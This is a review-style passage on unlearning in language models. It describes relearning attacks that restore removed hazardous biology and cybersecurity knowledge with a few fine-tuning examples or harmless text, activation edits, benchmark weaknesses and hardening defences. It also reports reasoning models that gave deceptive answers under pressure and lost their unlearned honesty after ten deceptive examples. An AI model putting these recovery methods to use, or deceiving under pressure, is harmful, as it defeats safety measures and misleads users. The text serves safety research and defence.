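A language model's internal representations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which are common to many texts. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning mostly changed these directions, and that relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. Their theory predicts that the fraction recovered in direction k is about 1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T), where σ_k² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. High-variance directions therefore recover within a few steps. But their attack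 trains on 80% of the forget set and tests on the rest. The theory extends to harmless text only if that text shares the same dominant directions, which they did not test.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, address benign relearning directly. Let s be the probability that a model's answer does not reveal the forgotten knowledge. The model's overall distribution of answers is then a mixture:

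P(answer) = s · P(answer | not revealing) + (1 − s) · P(answer | revealing)

Unlearning raises s, but it may leave the last term, P(answer | revealing), unchanged. In that case, the model rarely reveals the forgotten material, but when it does, it gives the same answers as before, so relearning only has to lower s.

Whether a relearn text does this depends on a term of the form (q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀKp, where p is the next-token distribution in the relearn text, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the model's next-token distributions when its answer will hide or reveal the knowledge, respectively. K measures how much training on a token in one context changes predictions in another. If the text is more strongly coupled to the revealing answers than to the hiding ones, the term is negative and lowers s, even if the text contains none of the forgotten material.

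The theory doesn't specify what makes the coupling strong, so it is compatible with both topic and structure as explanations. Yoon and colleagues provide some evidence on this question. Training on their questions about other authors pushed the unlearned model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would have. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors produced a much weaker match.

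Huang and colleagues found similar traces of other kinds of training in models that had returned to their old behaviour, though they did not test unlearning. They trained models to respond safely, then trained them on unsafe responses until their safety scores returned to the starting level. The models still gave the original safe responses a higher probability than an untouched model did, and the longer the safety training had lasted, the higher that probability was.

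Hu and colleagues call their explanation of benign relearning a "candidate" account. It covers unlearning methods that change token probabilities, such as gradient ascent and NPO, but not those that alter internal representations, such as RMU. It also covers only knowledge that a model gained through fine-tuning, because the theory assumes that K stays fairly stable, which does not hold during pre-training. The names experiment and TOFU meet both conditions, but WMDP fails the second because the models learned its hazardous knowledge in pre-training.

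## What later tests say about unlearning as a safety measure

Hu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that many current unlearning methods suppress a model's outputs without removing the knowledge behind them, and that testing only the unlearned model may create false confidence. They advise extra caution with unlearning based on fine-tuning if the aim is to limit what a model can reveal. They also encourage researchers to look beyond approximate, gradient-based methods and to evaluate unlearning with more than scores on forget and retain sets.

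The advice against relying on unlearning for safety is easier to defend than the general claim that current methods "simply suppress" outputs. A method is unsafe to rely on if people can easily recover the knowledge in a few cases, even if the method did erase some of it.

Hu and colleagues concede that prompt filters might block their attack, but such filters can protect only a hosted model. The same is true of guardrails, which are separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs. To get past these defenses, an attacker might also have to disguise the question, and Hu and colleagues did not test relearning combined with disguised questions. The host can also retest a customer's fine-tuned copy before deploying it. Screening the customer's training text would help less, because the text used for relearning looks harmless. For an open-weight model, any lasting protection has to be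 in the weights.

### Two independent tests

Two other groups reached similar results in autumn 2024 using different experiments. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning is better than training a model to refuse. They took a public version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU, made another with NPO, and trained a third to refuse questions on WMDP's hazardous subjects. The refusal training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which NPO adapts.

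They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the retain set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4% on these questions, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Protection | Before the attack | After fine-tuning on ten examples | After editing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

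The activation edit involves no fine-tuning. The researchers compared the internal activations of the original and protected models, found the main direction in which they differed at each layer, and removed it while the protected model was running. The main form of the edit requires the original model, which Hu's attacker does not have.

The refusal-trained model recovered less than the RMU model and more than the NPO model, so unlearning had no consistent advantage over refusal training, which it was supposed to improve on. Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples "unrelated", which slightly overstates it because WMDP's retain set includes general biology. The scores also come from multiple-choice questions, and RMU's unlearning had already failed in that format in Hu's test, while the model's written answers stayed broken.

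Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to measure whether the information is actually gone. Suppose a model must forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should be the same whichever year is correct, apart from random variation. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity tells you about another.

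To estimate this, they collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, had a model unlearn all of them, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. This attacker already has most of the forbidden facts, whereas Hu's may have only a few public articles. The attack is therefore less realistic, but it gives a better measurement because the researchers could train on hundreds of questions without teaching the model the test answers.

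After the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts that Llama 3 had learned in its original training. This held for unlearning by gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 53%, or roughly four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing.

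On questions about the dates of historical events, fine-tuning recovered much of the forgotten material even after Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. They also checked that their attack could detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The suppression lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and the attack raised it back to 83%.

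Their results differed for facts taught by fine-tuning. In the main test with invented birthdays, recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Knowledge from original training may therefore be harder to remove. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which first teach a model the facts it must forget, make unlearning look more effective than it is. But this result comes from a single dataset, and Hu and colleagues recovered some facts taught by fine-tuning.

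Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing knowledge completely, since making it very hard to reach could be enough. Unlearning that can be undone with ten examples does not meet even this weaker standard.

### What the usual benchmarks miss

Hu also co-wrote *Position* (2024), which critiques the benchmarks and appeared in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Thaker, Hu and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated their methods with separate forget and retain questions. They then made small, harmless changes to the questions, without fine-tuning or adversarial prompts.

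One change was to join two TOFU questions, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A model retrained without the forgotten author answered the question about the remembered author correctly and made up an answer to the other. A model unlearned with a preference-based method refused both. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognize forget-set questions and corrupts them before the model processes them. It more often blocked both answers, though in the published example it let both through. Gradient ascent did better on the paired questions, but its answers about remembered authors were worse to begin with.

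The researchers also changed the multiple-choice questions used to check that a model has kept its general knowledge. They replaced one wrong option with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a term common in WMDP's forget-set documents. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, but the RMU model's accuracy dropped to nearly the level of guessing. RMU had apparently trained the model to fail when certain words appeared, even in a harmless question.

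Thaker and colleagues also showed that a system can score almost perfectly on an unlearning benchmark when its model has unlearned nothing. They wrote a filter that refuses whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in a TOFU question or answer, and it failed on only one question. ECO's classifier did well on WMDP partly because the standard heading on many retain-set questions included the word "college". Without the headings, its accuracy fell to 37%. A guardrail used to block relearning could likewise pass a benchmark and still fail on questions that real users ask.

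BLUR extends these tests. Some questions do not clearly belong to either the forget set or the retain set. For example, Botox is a medical treatment made from a toxin that could also be a weapon, so it is unclear how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should answer a patient's question about it. BLUR uses a simpler test, which pairs an ordinary forget question with an unrelated retain question. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the retain question remained after unlearning.

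| Benchmark and unlearning method | Retain question alone | Paired with a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | .311 | .142 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | .302 | .151 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | .249 | .092 |
| RWKU, NPO | .191 | .053 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | .234 | .056 |
| WMDP, NPO | .188 | .057 |

Hu and colleagues report a two- to threefold drop on Harry Potter and RWKU and a larger one on WMDP. The table lacks an important control, the original model's score on the paired questions, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with unlearning. Any model may give a shorter or differently worded answer when it has two questions to answer. In one published example, the original model's two answers about the same theorem share little wording.

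BLUR also repeated the test with swapped multiple-choice options, using many forget-set terms instead of one. RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, while gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB were almost unaffected. This weakness seems specific to RMU rather than to unlearning in general.

### Attempts to make unlearning last

Sharpness-aware training, which researchers applied to unlearning at ICML 2025, is meant to help unlearning survive fine-tuning. It looks for parameters around which the model's error changes little, so that small changes from fine-tuning should undo little of the unlearning. Xiao and colleagues tested it under Deeb and Roger's attack. It sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability.

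Their own method, from May 2026, is based on their finding that relearning mostly reverses changes along a few dominant directions in a model's representations. They remove those directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss acts on less prominent directions instead. The table shows accuracy on WMDP questions before and after the attack. "MLP Breaking" pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and "CIR" is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each training update.

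| Method | Cybersecurity (original 57.6%) | Biology (original 64.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU + new method | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + new method | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

The last row is the best evidence here that hardening can work. After fine-tuning on four-fifths of the forget set, the model still scored close to chance on biology, and its MMLU score had dropped by less than one point before the attack. But the new method adds little to plain RMU, and much of the improvement comes from CIR. The attack also used only one kind of fine-tuning, and an attacker who knows about the defence may try others.

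Another approach, weight-space regularization, pushes the unlearned model's weights far from the original's, on the theory that this makes the removed knowledge harder to recover by fine-tuning. Its developers worked largely with image models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, questioned whether distance is the right goal for language models. They added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model until its weights were almost as far from the original's as those of a model they had unlearned. The noisy model still scored 56% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, compared with 58% originally. This is evidence against using distance as a measure of robustness, but the experiment didn't test the defence directly.

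A developer can also use distillation, which trains a fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the unlearned model but never appears in its outputs should have little chance of passing to the new one. Distillation takes more compute, however, because it requires another large training run, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

Chen and colleagues proposed their own defence in August 2026, which sets selected weights to zero. In a simple layer, weight W_ij multiplies input j, and the update it receives in fine-tuning is proportional to the size of that input. If the input is nearly zero on the attacker's text, fine-tuning can hardly change the weight. The method therefore looks for weights with a high value of

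F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^f / x_j^r

where x_j^f and x_j^r measure how active input j is on forget-set and retain-set text. It also penalizes weights that matter to the retain set. The researchers acknowledge that the argument weakens once an attacker has forget-set text, which makes those inputs active again.

On TOFU, they measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. They fine-tuned small Llama models on the forget and retain sets together. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the score rose from .105 to .742 after RMU, but only from .055 to .104 after the strongest version of pruning. Pruning also cut the model's general usefulness on the benchmark to .384, compared with .596 for a model retrained without the forget set.

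The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same trade-off. Pruning reduced its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 58% to 43%, and fine-tuning on retain-set text did not raise it. But the pruned model kept about half of its original advantage over guessing. Its MMLU score also fell from 79% to 67%, a large loss for partial forgetting.

Longer training weakened every defence. After ten passes through the combined forget and retain sets, extraction strength reached .999 for RMU, .820 for NPO and .752 for pruning. The model retrained without the forget set reached .365, because this attack trains directly on the forgotten answers. Part of the later recovery is therefore new learning, but the pruned model still learned the answers much faster than a model that had never seen them.

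### Does indirect text still work?

One result from Chen and colleagues seems to contradict Hu's main finding. When they compared relearn sets on TOFU, indirect text recovered very little. Fine-tuning an RMU model on the retain set raised its extraction strength only from .035 to .039, and fine-tuning on paraphrases of the forget set left it at .037. Fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together raised it to .461.

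But fine-tuning on the forget set alone also left the score at .038. If even training on the forgotten answers had almost no effect, the attack must have been too weak to show whether indirect text works. The forget set is small, so one pass through it involves few updates.

In the same researchers' main results, however, fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised RMU's score from .105 to .412, averaged over three sizes of forget set. TOFU's retain set contains questions about other authors in the same form as the forgotten questions, which is the kind of text Yoon and colleagues had found effective. How well indirect text works evidently depends on the unlearned model and on how long the attacker trains it.

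### When resistance is only damage

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent on Zephyr, which then scored 24.3% on the cybersecurity questions and only 25.4% after fine-tuning on retain-set text. Gradient ascent had also cut the model's MMLU score from 58.6% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, so its resistance to relearning doesn't show that the method is a good defence. The researchers excluded such models from their rankings.

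In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) offer a way to look for this kind of damage inside a model. They measure how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the model's error to its parameters on three kinds of text: the forget set, closely related material that the model should keep, and general writing. They call an update "globally destructive" if the change on general writing is at least three-quarters as large as the change nearer the target.

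Ataee and Triantafillou applied this measure to 12 unlearning methods and four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They found that methods with similar forgetting scores could have very different effects inside the model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, RMU changed the forget-set measure by 7.05% and the related-material measure by 6.04%, with overlapping margins of error. So even an update they class as partly localized may disturb related knowledge nearly as much as its target. As they point out, a large change does not prove that the knowledge is gone, so the measure complements a relearning attack but cannot replace one.

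### Removing a behaviour

Developers may also want a model to unlearn a habit rather than knowledge. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both models often made false statements under pressure, for example when told to agree with the user, even though they answered correctly when asked neutrally. One way to remove the habit was to train each model to answer under pressure as it did when asked neutrally.

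This reduced the rate of deceptive answers on new questions from 71% to 1% for QwQ and from 63% to 5% for the DeepSeek model. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples raised the rates to 65% and 83%. The same kind of training had much less effect on questions that the original models had answered honestly, so the attack did more than teach a new behavior.

After 100 steps of harmless training on the models' own honest answers to related questions, the deception rates were still about 2% and 6%. But this is a milder test than Hu's, because honest answers are examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

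Tang and Khanna then made the removal harder to undo by simulating the attacker during training. The rates stayed at 4% and 11% after an attack with ten deceptive examples, but on QwQ the protection failed with twenty-five. A more aggressive version of the ten-example attack also defeated the protection on both models.

The hardened QwQ followed 71% of harmless system instructions and kept 2 of the 30 secrets it was asked to keep. The original model followed 94% and kept 27. Most of that damage came from the basic removal method, but hardening made the model respond even less to context. Tang and Khanna's gentler method avoided most of these side effects, but without hardening, ten examples undid it almost as easily as they undid the basic method.
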